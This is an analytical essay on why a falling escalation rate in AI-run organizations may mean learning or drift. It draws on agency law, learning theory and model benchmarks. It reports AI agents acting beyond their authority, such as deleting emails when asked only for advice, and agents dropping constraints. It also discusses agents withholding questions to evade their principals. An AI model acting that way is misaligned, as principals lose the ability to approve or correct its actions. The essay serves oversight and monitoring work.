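# Falling escalation rates as a sign of drift in AI-run organizations

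## What a falling escalation rate measures

An AI-run organization is a group of AI agents with different roles that communicate and work toward a common goal with little day-to-day human direction. It acts on behalf of one or more principals, the people or bodies whose instructions bind its agents, such as an owner, a board or a public agency. No set of instructions covers everything, so the agents eventually meet novel cases, which neither the instructions nor the principals' earlier answers settle. An agent can then decide alone or make an escalation, which means asking its human principals for instructions before acting. The escalation rate is the number of escalations divided by the number of all decisions the organization makes in the same period.

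Principals can calculate the escalation rate from a message log, and they have reason to expect it to fall over time, since each answer teaches the agents something. But evasion, which means withholding or timing questions to avoid the principals' answer, also lowers the rate. Evasion can lead to drift, a gradual move of the organization's conduct away from what its principals direct or would direct. A falling rate is therefore equally consistent with agents understanding their principals better and with agents no longer consulting them on anything awkward.

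Researchers have already built small organizations of this kind. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a consultancy, in which managers, specialists and interns email one another to produce a proposal for a client, and a software team, in which a project manager splits a product brief into tickets for coding agents. The coding agents have to get a peer's approval for their work. These requests go to another agent and no human sees them, so they are not escalations, and an organization can have many such checks with an escalation rate of zero.

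### When doubt calls for a question

Lawyers have long faced the same problem with human agents. The usual American reference is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of the common-law rules. An agent acts on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control (section 1.01), and must act only within its actual authority and comply with the principal's lawful instructions (section 8.09). These rules are written for cases where both parties are persons, and they don't make a language model an agent in the legal sense, but they are useful here because they set out in detail what acting for somebody else involves.

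Neither duty obliges an agent to ask about everything. Under section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reprints and explains, an agent has authority to do whatever the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". This authority depends on the agent's reasonable understanding when it decides how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the agent must read the phrase as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context. An agent who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's account. An agent who agrees to buy first-edition gaming books may sign the purchase contract, but not if the seller, the principal's enemy from school, has added a clause that sends the principal's bullying claims to arbitration.

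Whether a case is novel depends on the agent's authority, not just on whether the case is unfamiliar. Buying the first tank of gasoline in a strange state is unfamiliar, but the agent doesn't need to call the principal about it. The book contract is routine except for one odd clause, which takes it outside the agent's authority. Authority can also lapse under section 3.09, when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer assent. Even a task that agents have carried out many times can therefore become an open question when the facts around it change.

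Something similar happened in *Gardenhire v. Phoenix Title and Trust Co* (Krucker, 1970), a case before the Arizona Court of Appeals. William Gardenhire and his former wife had sold land for $18,000, with $5,000 down and the rest in monthly installments of at least $200. He instructed the escrow company to pass his share of each monthly payment to her as child support, and he kept the right to stop the arrangement on sixty days' notice. In 1963 the buyers paid off the remaining $9,749.31, as their contract allowed, and the company sent the proceeds to the former wife without consulting him. A year later he learned that the children were in foster homes and tried to rescind his instructions, but the money had already been paid out.

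The company won at trial, but the appeals court reversed. An agent who misreads ambiguous instructions in good faith is normally not liable. Krucker relied on the limit to that rule in the older, second Restatement, under which an agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" ordinarily has no authority to act and must ask the principal for more definite instructions. Child support is paid monthly, and an instruction about monthly payments does not plainly cover a lump sum.

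Because the standard uses the word "should", the company could not have defended itself by proving that nobody there had noticed the ambiguity. The breach of duty is the same whether nobody thought of the question or somebody suppressed it. For anyone diagnosing problems in an organization, however, these are different faults, and the escalation rate does not distinguish between them.

Urgency can excuse an agent for acting before asking. Under Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013), an agent may disobey if doing so is clearly in the principal's interest and there is too little time to communicate with the principal. The Swiss statute, *The Code of Obligations* (1911), requires that circumstances prevent the agent from obtaining permission and that the agent can safely assume the principal would have given it. The German Civil Code's title *Mandate, contract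 for the management of the affairs of another* goes further by requiring even an agent with good grounds to expect approval to notify the principal first and wait for the decision, unless postponement entails danger.

Those three rules concern departures from instructions. Saylor Academy's *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency* gives the American emergency rule for acts that would ordinarily need specific permission. If unforeseen circumstances arise and the agent cannot practicably reach the principal, it may do what is reasonably necessary to prevent substantial loss. Every human answer is slow compared with an AI agent that works in seconds, but the delay creates an emergency only if waiting would seriously harm the principal.

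### Permission requests, information requests and reports

An escalation can request permission or information. A permission request asks whether the agent may do something, such as sell a cargo of fruit before it spoils. An information request asks for a fact the agent lacks, such as which of two ports the owners prefer. Only a permission request gives the principals a proposal they can refuse. Principals do better to count the two separately, because in a combined count a steady stream of information requests can hide the disappearance of permission requests.

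An agent that acted in an emergency certainly owes its principals a report, but a report made afterwards is not an escalation, because by then they can only object to what the agent has done. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example of an agent acting before it reports. Emily asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list of suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few messages. Although nothing important is lost, Emily had asked for advice and the agent made the decision for her.

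Zhang and colleagues then measured how often AI agents overstep in this way. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases and ran each with four models at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for 6,864 runs in all. A simulated principal stayed reachable throughout and replied only when contacted. It acknowledged proposals within the assignment, refused those outside it, and answered clarifying questions without widening the agent's authority. The agents took an action outside their authority in 19.2% of runs. They did so in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the principal before completing the task, and in 21.6% of the runs where they did not.

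That difference is only a correlation. Agents that ask may be more careful in other ways, and some tasks may make both questions and good conduct more likely. The experiment also tested single agents on single tasks, outside any organization. Still, it is some evidence that consultation matters for AI agents roughly as the law assumes it does for human agents, and that a drop in how often agents ask questions deserves attention.

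### Three factors behind one number

Suppose that an organization escalates only novel cases. Its escalation rate is then a product of three shares:

escalation rate = (novel cases ÷ all decisions) × (cases recognized as novel ÷ novel cases) × (cases asked about ÷ cases recognized as novel)

Multiplying the last two factors gives the escalation rate on novel cases, the share of novel cases in which the organization asked before acting. This figure corresponds most closely to the agent's duty. The overall rate depends on it, but also on how many novel cases arise, which the agents may not control.

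Because the factors multiply, a fall in any one of them lowers the overall rate in proportion if the other two stay constant. The rate halves if half as many novel cases arise, if the agents recognize half as large a share of them, or if the agents ask about half as large a share of those they recognize. A rise in one factor can also hide a fall in another. If novel cases double but the agents ask about half as large a share of them, the rate stays the same.

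Whether an agent recognizes something it should escalate depends partly on how much of the job it can see, and an agent that sees only its own ticket may find nothing to ask about. Shen and colleagues compared their organizations with single agents running the same model on 12 tasks. On average, the organizations met business goals better but followed the developer's behavior specification less closely. The researchers attributed part of the gap to the division of labor, because agents working on narrow sub-problems dropped constraints that applied to the whole task.

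Escalation depends on an agent choosing to ask and, in an organization, on its doubt reaching someone who will pass it on. In the consultancy experiment, when some agents refused to work on a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on, and the agent that assembled the final document was less likely to refuse. Questions could reasonably be guessed to get lost the same way, but Shen and colleagues studied refusals and finished work, not escalations. They also do not claim that every model behaves as these agents did.

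In a hypothetical freight company, AI agents make 10,000 decisions a month about routes, prices and claims for their principals, the family that owns it. They ask the owners only about novel cases, such as when a port strike strands a load of fruit and no instruction covers selling a customer's cargo. In month 1 the agents meet 400 novel cases and ask about 240 of them. The escalation rate, measured over all decisions, is 2.4%, while the rate on novel cases is 60%. In month 12 they ask 60 questions, and the escalation rate has dropped to 0.6%.

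In history A, only 100 cases in month 12 were novel, because the owners' earlier answers had settled most of the questions that used to be open. The agents still escalated 60% of these novel cases. In history B, 400 cases were novel that month, as many as at the start, and the agents escalated 15% of them. In both histories, the owners see 60 questions and an escalation rate of 0.6%.

History B can happen in two ways. Suppose that in month 1 the agents recognized 320 of the 400 novel cases and asked about three quarters of those. By month 12 they may miss most novel cases but still ask about three quarters of the ones they recognize. Or they may recognize as many as before but ask about few of them. The table also counts withheld questions, those an agent recognized as open but chose not to ask.

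| | Month 1 | Month 12, history A | Month 12, history B: cases missed | Month 12, history B: questions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Novel cases | 400 | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Recognized as novel | 320 | 80 | 80 | 320 |
| Asked about | 240 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Withheld questions | 80 | 20 | 20 | 260 |
| Escalation rate | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
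| Escalation rate on novel cases | 60% | 60% | 15% | 15% |

Some of the 260 withheld questions may not have been evasion, because they concerned true emergencies or matters too trivial to be worth an owner's time. Counting withheld questions also misses some of the damage, since agents that fail to notice a novel case can also do something the owners would have hated. A would-be refusal is an action that agents take without asking and that the principals would have forbidden if asked. If the owners would have forbidden one in ten of the novel cases that never reached them, history A contains 4 would-be refusals in month 12, and either version of history B contains 34. The one-in-ten share is assumed for convenience, and the true share would be higher where agents withhold precisely the questions they expect the owners to answer with a no.

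Whether 0.6% is too low depends on the baseline, which is the escalation rate expected of a faithful organization given its experience and the cases it meets. In history A, novel cases have become rarer, so the baseline has fallen and the agents' escalation rate has fallen with it. In history B, the supply of novel cases doesn't explain the fall. The owners can't tell which baseline applies from their message log, because it contains the 60 questions but no record of the open cases that the agents didn't escalate. To learn whether there were 40 or 340 such cases, someone has to sample the decisions that were never escalated and judge which of them were open.

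## How far questions should fall as an organization learns

An agent that is unsure what its principals want can ask them, which takes up their time, or act, which may cost them more. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, compare the expected costs of the two. If the agent's chance of being right is p, acting costs on average (1 − p) times the cost of an error, while asking costs the same whatever the answer turns out to be. The agent should therefore ask whenever

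p < 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

If an error is four times as bad as a question, the threshold is 75%. At twenty times it is 95%, and at a hundred times 99%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold does as well, provided that the agent accurately estimates p, its chance of being right. With a 75% threshold, an agent that overestimates p by ten points will act on cases where p is only 65%. Acting on such a case is, on average, 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 times as bad as asking.

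An agent can follow this rule unchanged for years and still ask fewer and fewer questions, because learning raises p. Suppose an agent handles 900 refund requests a month with a threshold of 75%. At first it has a 90% chance of being right on 600 of them and a 60% chance on the other 300, so it asks 300 questions. The answers teach it how the principals treat 200 of those 300 requests, and its chance of being right on them rises to 90%. It now asks 100 questions a month. If each error burdens the principals as much as four questions, their monthly burden falls from the equivalent of 540 questions (300 questions plus 60 errors) to 420 (100 questions plus 80 errors). The agent makes more errors than before because it decides 200 more requests alone. A fall in questions with a slight rise in errors is therefore not enough to show that something is wrong.

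Better judgment can also push the rate up. Suppose instead that the agent starts with an 80% chance of being right on each of the 900 requests and can't tell which ones are risky. It never asks, and it makes 180 errors. Later it learns to separate 600 requests that it gets right 95% of the time from 300 that it gets right half the time. Without asking, it would still be right 80% of the time overall, but it now asks about the 300 and makes only 30 errors. So a new organization that asks almost nothing may not yet know where it is ignorant, and a faithful one may ask more in its second month than in its first.

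The rule assumes that whoever answers is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026), a preprint about small language models that hand work to larger ones, drops this assumption. If the helper is right with probability q, the threshold for an agent about to give its final answer becomes q minus the same cost ratio. A helper who is right 95% of the time lowers the threshold from 75% to 70%. This hardly matters for permission requests, since the principals are the authority on what they allow. It matters more for information requests. If owners are only guessing which port is less congested, the agent should ask them less often than if they knew.

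A lawyer might object to any rule that lets an agent act when it is only 76% sure of what its principals want. The agent has authority only if it reasonably believes they have agreed, and a fair chance that they would agree is not enough. A rule that weighs the harm of errors against the burden of questions can meet part of this objection by treating unauthorized acts as very harmful. If an unauthorized act counts as a thousand times worse than a question, the agent needs to be 99.9% sure before acting. But the principals have to set that weight, because an agent that sets it for itself can justify never asking by deciding that errors do little harm.

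### Learning from a mentor

The threshold rule takes the agent's chance of being right as given. Learning theory addresses how many questions the agent needs to ask before that chance is high enough. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a long series of T situations. In each one, the agent either picks an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. The product of these probabilities for the actions taken is the agent's chance of getting through the whole series safely. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through safely minus its own. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

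The main result rests on three assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy, though not necessarily the best one.
- The agent can carry lessons over between similar situations, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Using the mentor's action for one situation in another lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between them.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and could learn if no error were fatal. In technical terms, the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the situations are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of answers the class can produce. If it can produce every pattern, past answers carry no information about the next one.

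The algorithm then works as follows:

1. The agent draws up a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the whole class, and gives each the same weight.
2. In every situation it queries the mentor with a small fixed probability, however familiar the situation looks. After such a query it cuts the weight of the candidates that got the answer wrong.
3. If it made no random query, it draws a candidate at random, favoring those with more weight, and notes the action that this candidate recommends.
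4. It searches its record of past requests for help for a similar situation in which the mentor chose that same action. If it finds one, it takes the action.
5. If it finds none, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and adds the situation to its record.

The random queries keep errors rare by ruling out bad candidates, and the search for a similar situation limits the harm from each error, because an action the mentor chose in a similar situation cannot be much worse than the right one. Plaut and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the agent's expected regret and the share of situations in which it queries the mentor both approach zero as T grows. An agent can therefore stop asking for help almost entirely and remain nearly as safe as its mentor, so a falling rate of questions can be compatible with good conduct.

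The theorem is a weaker guide than it sounds to what principals should see from month to month. The share of queries shrinks as the planned series gets longer, but it does not necessarily shrink steadily during the series. The learner makes random queries at a constant rate throughout, and only its requests about unfamiliar situations become less frequent. Some of the random queries also concern familiar cases, so the learner's overall escalation rate would be higher than its novel cases alone would justify.

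Progress can also be extremely slow. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the share of queries shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of situations. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many situations when n is 1, and 4.4 trillion times as many when n is 10. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to settings where each action affects which situations come next, so that an agent can end up somewhere the mentor would never have gone. They also improve the bound, which lowers those figures to 16 and 4.2 million. They still describe it as "only barely sublinear" when n is large, because their agent starts with no knowledge and has to cover the whole space of situations with queries.

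These bounds are upper limits on how many questions one cautious learner needs in the worst case. Language models start with a great deal of knowledge, so a real organization should need far fewer, which means the bounds cannot show that it is asking too few. The 2025 algorithm also has to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases. They acknowledge that building one is still a major open problem.

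The 2024 paper's other theorem sets a floor on the number of questions. If the policy class isn't assumed to be learnable, any agent whose share of queries goes to zero has worst-case regret approaching 1, the highest possible value. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. Plaut and colleagues prove this by dividing the possible situations into many small sections and letting the right action vary between them with no pattern, so an answer about one section doesn't help with the others. If the number of sections grows faster than the number of queries, the agent has to guess in most of them.

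In this proof, with a million decisions, ten thousand sections and L equal to 1, a wrong action never carries more than a 1-in-20,000 risk of catastrophe. But an agent that guesses throughout is wrong about half the time, and its chance of getting through all million decisions without a catastrophe is around four in a million. Faithful agents must therefore keep asking at a steady rate in a line of business where the principals' answer in one matter doesn't help predict their answer in the next. If the rate falls there, the principals should worry even if nobody is evading anything.

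### When principals change their minds

Owners change what they want, for example after they sell a division, take on debt or read about a scandal at a competitor. The algorithm above handles this badly because its record of answers never expires. Once the mentor has approved an action in one situation, the agent always treats similar situations as familiar, and it keeps taking the action even after the mentor has turned against it. The agent can discover the change only through its random queries.

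Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, study learning when the correct policy can change its answer to at most a fraction Δ of all possible cases from each case to the next. They report an older result for policies that consist of n separate cutoffs, each free to move. No learner can guarantee an error rate below about √(nΔ) ÷ 7.4 on such a policy, even if it has seen the right answer to every earlier case. With 100 cutoffs and a Δ of one in 10,000, that comes to about 1.4%. More experience does not lower this limit, because old answers go out of date as new ones come in.

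Drift therefore also sets a minimum number of questions. Suppose the principals have a 2% chance each month of changing their answer to a given kind of case, and the agent learns of changes only by asking. After 14 months it can still be 75% sure that an old answer holds, but after 15 months it cannot. Under the threshold rule, if an error is four times as bad as asking a question, the agent should ask again at that point. If an error is twenty times as bad, it should ask again in the third month. An organization with 600 settled kinds of case would ask about 40 repeat questions a month in the first situation and 200 in the second, assuming that every kind keeps coming up.

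The rate of questions should jump after an abrupt change. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, built a robot learner that behaves this way. A human taught a robot arm to wipe along a line drawing with a straight stroke, then later switched to a zigzag. The robot keeps a margin of uncertainty around each planned movement. It widens the margin when the human's actual movement falls outside it, and narrows the margin a little when the movement falls inside. It asks for help when the margin is wide. After the switch, it asked for help more often than robots using earlier methods and learned the new stroke faster.

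The margin changes only when the robot sees what the human would do, so a robot that never asked and was never corrected would keep making straight strokes. Zhao and colleagues therefore let the human occasionally step in unasked. Principals who change their minds can likewise save their agents many questions by announcing the change. If they don't, they rely on the agents to keep checking answers that look settled.

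Entering a new field raises the number of questions for a different reason. The principals' wishes may not have changed, but the new cases are very different from any in the agent's record. In the 2024 bound on queries, one term grows with the nth power of the distance between the most dissimilar situations the agent has met, where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. If n is three, doubling that distance multiplies the term by eight. If an organization moves from trucking into shipping and asks no more questions than before, either its old instructions carry over unusually well or it has failed to notice how much they leave open.

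### Learners that are not allowed to guess

Plaut and colleagues let their agent make errors as long as each one does little harm. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a stricter standard. For every case, the learner must either give an answer that is correct to within a set tolerance or admit that it doesn't know, and then it observes the outcome. A single wrong answer makes the whole run a failure. The learner has to keep the probability of failure below a chosen limit and the number of "I don't know" replies under a fixed cap, however many cases arrive. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) relates this standard to a rule that penalizes both errors and abstentions. If the learner saw the right answer in every round, "knows what it knows" learning would be the case in which the penalty for an error is infinitely larger than the penalty for an abstention, which puts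 the threshold for acting at 100%.

Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with a bar. One regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know who the two are but wants to predict from the guest list whether a fight will break out. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible guest lists, and an owner who only memorizes outcomes may have to say "I don't know" once for each. A cleverer owner lists the 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. She makes a prediction when all the remaining pairs imply the same outcome, and says "I don't know" when they don't. Each time she says it, the actual outcome eliminates at least one pair, so she says it fewer than 90 times in total.

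Two faithful learners can thus see the same cases and make no errors, yet differ more than tenfold in how many questions they might need to ask. So a baseline from one organization may be useless for another whose agents reason differently.

For some kinds of instruction, the ban on guessing can greatly increase the number of questions an agent must ask. Suppose that the principals approve a deal only if it meets certain conditions, and the agent has to find out which of n possible conditions those are. If it may guess "no" whenever it is unsure, it will make at most n + 1 errors. If it may not guess, it may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions. With twenty possible conditions, that means at most 21 errors with guessing, or roughly a thousand questions without it. Where turning down a good deal does little harm, an agent can reasonably save its principals many questions by declining whenever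 it is in doubt. An unasked question is therefore much less worrying when the agent then does nothing than when it acts.

An agent also needs to ask more questions when its owners are inconsistent. If they always give the same answer to a question, the agent only has to ask it once. But if they approve the same discount on some days and reject it on others, the agent can at best learn how often they approve it. By Li and colleagues' formula for estimating a coin's bias, the agent would need 185 answers to estimate that frequency to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. Owners could reduce the number of questions by first agreeing among themselves on what to approve.

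Li and colleagues assume that the correct rule is among those the learner is considering, and they leave the case where it isn't as an open problem. When an organization has new owners, the correct rule may well be one its agents aren't considering. The interpretations they still consider possible may then all agree and all be wrong, so the agents stop asking questions when they have the most to learn.

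### How quickly new kinds of case run out

None of these results predicts how often an organization will meet a new kind of case. A simple formula, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the probability that the next case will be of a kind not seen before. It divides the number of kinds that have come up exactly once by the total number of cases so far. If a firm has 10,000 cases on file, as many as the freight company decides in a month, and 120 kinds occurred exactly once, the estimate is 120 ÷ 10,000, or 1.2%.

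This works because a case that is the only one of its kind in the file would have been new if it had arrived last. The file has 120 such cases out of 10,000. If the order of arrival doesn't matter, each case was equally likely to arrive last, so the last case had a 120 in 10,000 chance of being new, and the next case has about the same chance.

The estimate goes wrong when the order of the cases matters. A port strike may produce fifty similar claims in a week and then none for years. Someone who calculates the estimate during that week will find few kinds that occurred only once and will expect too little novelty afterwards. The estimate can also mislead a firm that enters a new market, because its past cases come from the old one. The result also depends on how finely somebody has sorted the cases. If there are only a dozen broad kinds, such as "claims" and "prices", almost no case will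 look new.

The instructions may already cover a new kind of case, so not every new kind calls for a question. If an estimated 1.2% of decisions involve a new kind and the instructions settle half of all new kinds, about 0.6% of decisions will call for a question.

The Good-Turing estimate covers only the next case. Heaps' law describes how the number of kinds grows over many cases. Harold Heaps set it out in a 1978 book on information retrieval, where the kinds are the different words in a growing collection of text. After N cases, the number of kinds is roughly K × N^β, where K and β are constants fitted to the data. New kinds arrive at a rate proportional to N^(β−1). With β at 0.5, they arrive a tenth as often at case 10,000 as at case 100, and the rate halves each time the number of cases quadruples.

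The table applies the law to a firm that decides 10,000 cases a month. With K at 2.4, the chance that case 10,000 is of a new kind is 1.2%, as above.

| Month | Cases so far | Kinds so far | New kinds that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 240 | 240 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 339 | 99 |
| 12 | 120,000 | 831 | 35 |
| 24 | 240,000 | 1,176 | 25 |

In this example, new kinds become 85% rarer over the first year without any change in how the agents behave. They drop by less than a third between months 12 and 24. Principals should therefore expect questions to fall steeply at first. If questions keep halving every few months in the second year, they are falling much faster than new kinds are.

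Heaps' law is a regularity observed in texts and other collections, and a firm's cases may not follow it. If the business can produce only so many kinds of case, new kinds eventually run out and the law predicts too much novelty. If the firm expands, or its customers start doing new things, the law predicts too little. The prediction also depends heavily on the exponent, β. With β at 0.8, new kinds still arrive about 40% as often at case 10,000 as at case 100. Principals should fit the curve to their own records and refit it after any major change in the business.

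### Questions that other agents answer

In an organization with several levels, a question that an agent can't answer may never need to reach the human principals. Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) models how organizations divide problem solving among levels. Production workers meet a stream of problems, some common and some rare. Learning to solve a problem takes effort, so the workers learn the most common ones and pass the rest up to specialists. The specialists pass up what they can't solve, and only exceptional problems reach the top. Specialists spend time on every problem they receive, including those they can't solve.

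Suppose that workers can solve 90% of their problems and that each referral takes a specialist a fifth of the time a worker spends on a problem. One specialist can then support 50 workers. If the workers learn to solve 95%, referrals halve and the same specialist can support 100. In Garicano's model, when learning becomes easier, lower levels handle more problems alone, and the problems they still pass up are rarer. When referrals take less of a helper's time, workers learn less and ask more.

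An AI-run organization experiences both changes, but in different places. Its agents can consult one another quickly and with little effort, so the model predicts many questions among them. A human principal's time is as scarce as before, so fewer questions should reach the top, and those that do should be unusual. If owners still hear about ordinary discounts but no longer about anything unusual, better knowledge at the lower levels is a poor explanation.

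In Garicano's model, workers lack knowledge but have no reason to hide problems from the people above them, and anyone could learn the solutions with enough effort. A manager agent that has learned from the owners' earlier answers can properly settle a question about which route is fastest, and often one about what the owners would want, but it cannot give a permission that only the owners can give. When questions stop at a manager agent, the baseline for the owners' inbox should fall only by the number of questions that the manager had the knowledge and authority to answer.

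### What a baseline has to take into account

A rough baseline for the firm in the table shows how these influences combine. Assume that the instructions leave half of all new kinds of case open, that the agents ask about each of these the first time it comes up, and that they rely on an answer for 15 months. The firm's owners would then expect 120 questions in month 1, about 50 in month 2 and about 16 in month 15. In month 16, the answers from month 1 expire. If all those kinds of case came up again, the agents would ask 120 repeat questions on top of about 15 new ones. The true number would be lower because many kinds of case occur only once, but a faithful organization's questions could still rise severalfold in a single month.

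The baseline therefore depends on experience and on how many new kinds of cases come up. The owners should measure experience by the number of relevant answers the agents have received, not by months of operation. An agent learns less from processing ten thousand identical invoices than from fifty answers about different disputes. The owners also need to estimate how many cases are of new kinds and how many of those the instructions don't settle. If they know only how long the organization has been running, they will take a drop in questions as a sign of competence even when it happened because few new kinds of cases came up.

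The confidence an agent should have before acting without asking depends on the stakes. A single escalation rate for the whole organization therefore mixes cases where that threshold is 75% with cases where it is 99%. If the firm takes on many more small orders, its overall rate will fall even if its agents treat large orders as before. Owners can avoid this by keeping a separate baseline for each level of stakes, but there will be few cases at the highest level, so a drop from four questions a month to one may be chance.

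After a change of mandate, such as a new owner, a new market or a reversal of policy, the owners have to reset part of the baseline. The organization may still be able to rely on its experience with routes and suppliers, but it may have to relearn how much risk the owners will accept. The date of the change belongs in the record next to the escalation rate, because without it a control chart or any other comparison over time will use the old pattern as the norm.

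These inputs are only as accurate as the records they come from. The agents label the cases, and labels that are too broad make the business look more settled than it is. The baseline then falls along with the number of questions, so the two still match. Someone other than the agents should therefore check at least some of the labels.

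## Why the rate can fall without better judgment or evasion

A baseline escalation rate calculated from the agents' experience and new kinds of case is valid only while the rest of the organization stays the same. Companies replace the language model behind their agents, rewrite prompts, add tools, change who approves what, and put new agents between the old ones and the owners. Any of these changes can cut the escalation rate within a day, even though the agents have learned nothing about what the owners want and are not avoiding an answer from them.

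### A change of model

Two models with the same chance of being right about a case can still differ on whether to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who derived the threshold rule for asking, also measured the thresholds that eight language models from four families use in practice. They used records of real human decisions: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved an application, whether crowdworkers labeled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two movies a viewer rated higher.

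In each trial, a model read a case together with a hint about how predictable such cases are, such as that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then saw that prediction and chose either to act on it or to hand the case to a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju plotted how often each model escalated against how reliable the hints were, and fitted a straight line. A model's implicit threshold is the hint reliability at which its line crosses a 50% escalation rate.

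| Family | Readier to act | Readier to ask |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini: 53% | GPT-5-nano: 91% |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-9B: 56% | Qwen3.5-397B: 81% |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 24B: 85% | Mixtral 8x7B: over 100% |
| Llama | Llama 4 Maverick: 92% | Llama 3.3 70B: over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that the line stays above 50% even for a perfectly reliable hint, so the model always hands over most cases. Every model handed over fewer cases when the hints were more reliable, so each model's decisions depended partly on its chance of being right. But the models' overall levels differed widely even within a family, by 25 points between the two Qwen models and 38 between the two GPT-5 models. The larger Qwen model hands over cases much more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini does so much less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano, so size doesn't predict the direction of the difference.

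If agents' chance of being right were spread evenly between 50% and 100% across an organization's cases, they would escalate about 62% of cases with the larger Qwen model's threshold of 81%, and about 12% with the smaller model's threshold of 56%. A company that switched to the smaller model to save money would therefore see escalations fall by about four fifths. The real drop would probably be smaller, because the models' behavior changes gradually around the threshold and some of the measured curves rise in places.

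A model's confidence matters as well as its threshold, since agents rarely get a hint about how reliable they are. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated this confidence by removing the hint, measuring how often each model escalated, and finding the hinted level of reliability that had produced the same rate. On average, the models behaved as if they were right 76% to 97% of the time, when they were actually right 75% to 80% of the time. More confident models did not always escalate less. Mixtral 8x7B was the most confident and still escalated heavily. GPT-5-mini's average confidence of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but only because its errors canceled out. It underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on toxic comments. An organization that moved to such a model could see escalations rise in one department and fall in another,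 with little change in the total.

Even changing a setting within one model can lower the rate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran Qwen3.5-9B with and without extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it answers. They scored its choices against the 75% threshold for errors that are four times as bad as a question. With thinking, its predictions became more accurate and it escalated less. A more accurate model has less to ask about, but this one now acted too often, and the share of its escalation decisions that were correct did not improve (61.9% with thinking, 62.0% without it). An owner would have seen better work and fewer questions, and could easily have concluded that the agent had become better at deciding when to ask. The runs with thinking used a fifth as many cases as the others, so the figures are rough. GPT-5-mini did make better escalation decisions with more reasoning,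 rising from 64.7% to 73.2% correct.

Both models did best when they reasoned more and the prompt also said that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating. Qwen3.5-9B then reached 78.8% and GPT-5-mini 87.1%. On its own, the added sentence improved GPT-5-mini's score by 11 points and Qwen3.5-9B's by only 2. An instruction that keeps one model escalating at the right rate may do almost nothing for its successor, so reusing a prompt word for word does not guarantee that the agents will behave the same way.

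The experiment covered only yes-or-no predictions with fixed costs, and newer models will have different thresholds. But owners can apply the same method by running a sample of last month's cases through both the old model and the new one before they switch. They will then know how much of any later fall to attribute to the switch.

### A change of format or tools

Agents may ask less often, even with the same model, if the company changes how decisions reach them. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measured this with 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each scenario gives the model a user's instruction, some context and a proposed action, and the model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Most scenarios form 48 pairs that differ in a single feature, such as whether the user requested the action or whether anyone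 can undo it. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the proposed action is either to move a thumbnail to the trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, or to delete it permanently. Ten models from five families each judged every scenario five times.

Pochampally then gave the models 48 of these scenarios in five formats that all asked for the same decision: the original menu of options, the same menu in varying order, a shorter version, a policy-style version, and an open question with no options. The share of cases in which a model chose to act shifted by at most 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8, but by as much as 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B. The policy-style version caused the largest shift for eight of the ten models. So a company that rewrites its agents' instructions to read like a compliance manual may change how often they ask, even if the new text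 permits exactly what the old one did. Models that answered consistently when a question was repeated also tended to shift less between formats, so owners can easily gauge their exposure by repeating questions and checking whether the answers change.

All ten models also asked for permission less often when they had to do the work themselves than when they only judged a proposed action. Pochampally gave them the same 48 scenarios as tasks, with 15 simulated tools and a way to ask the user a question, but did not show them the proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgments, more than any other model, and in 4.2% of its tasks, less than all but one. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell by only 3.3 points.

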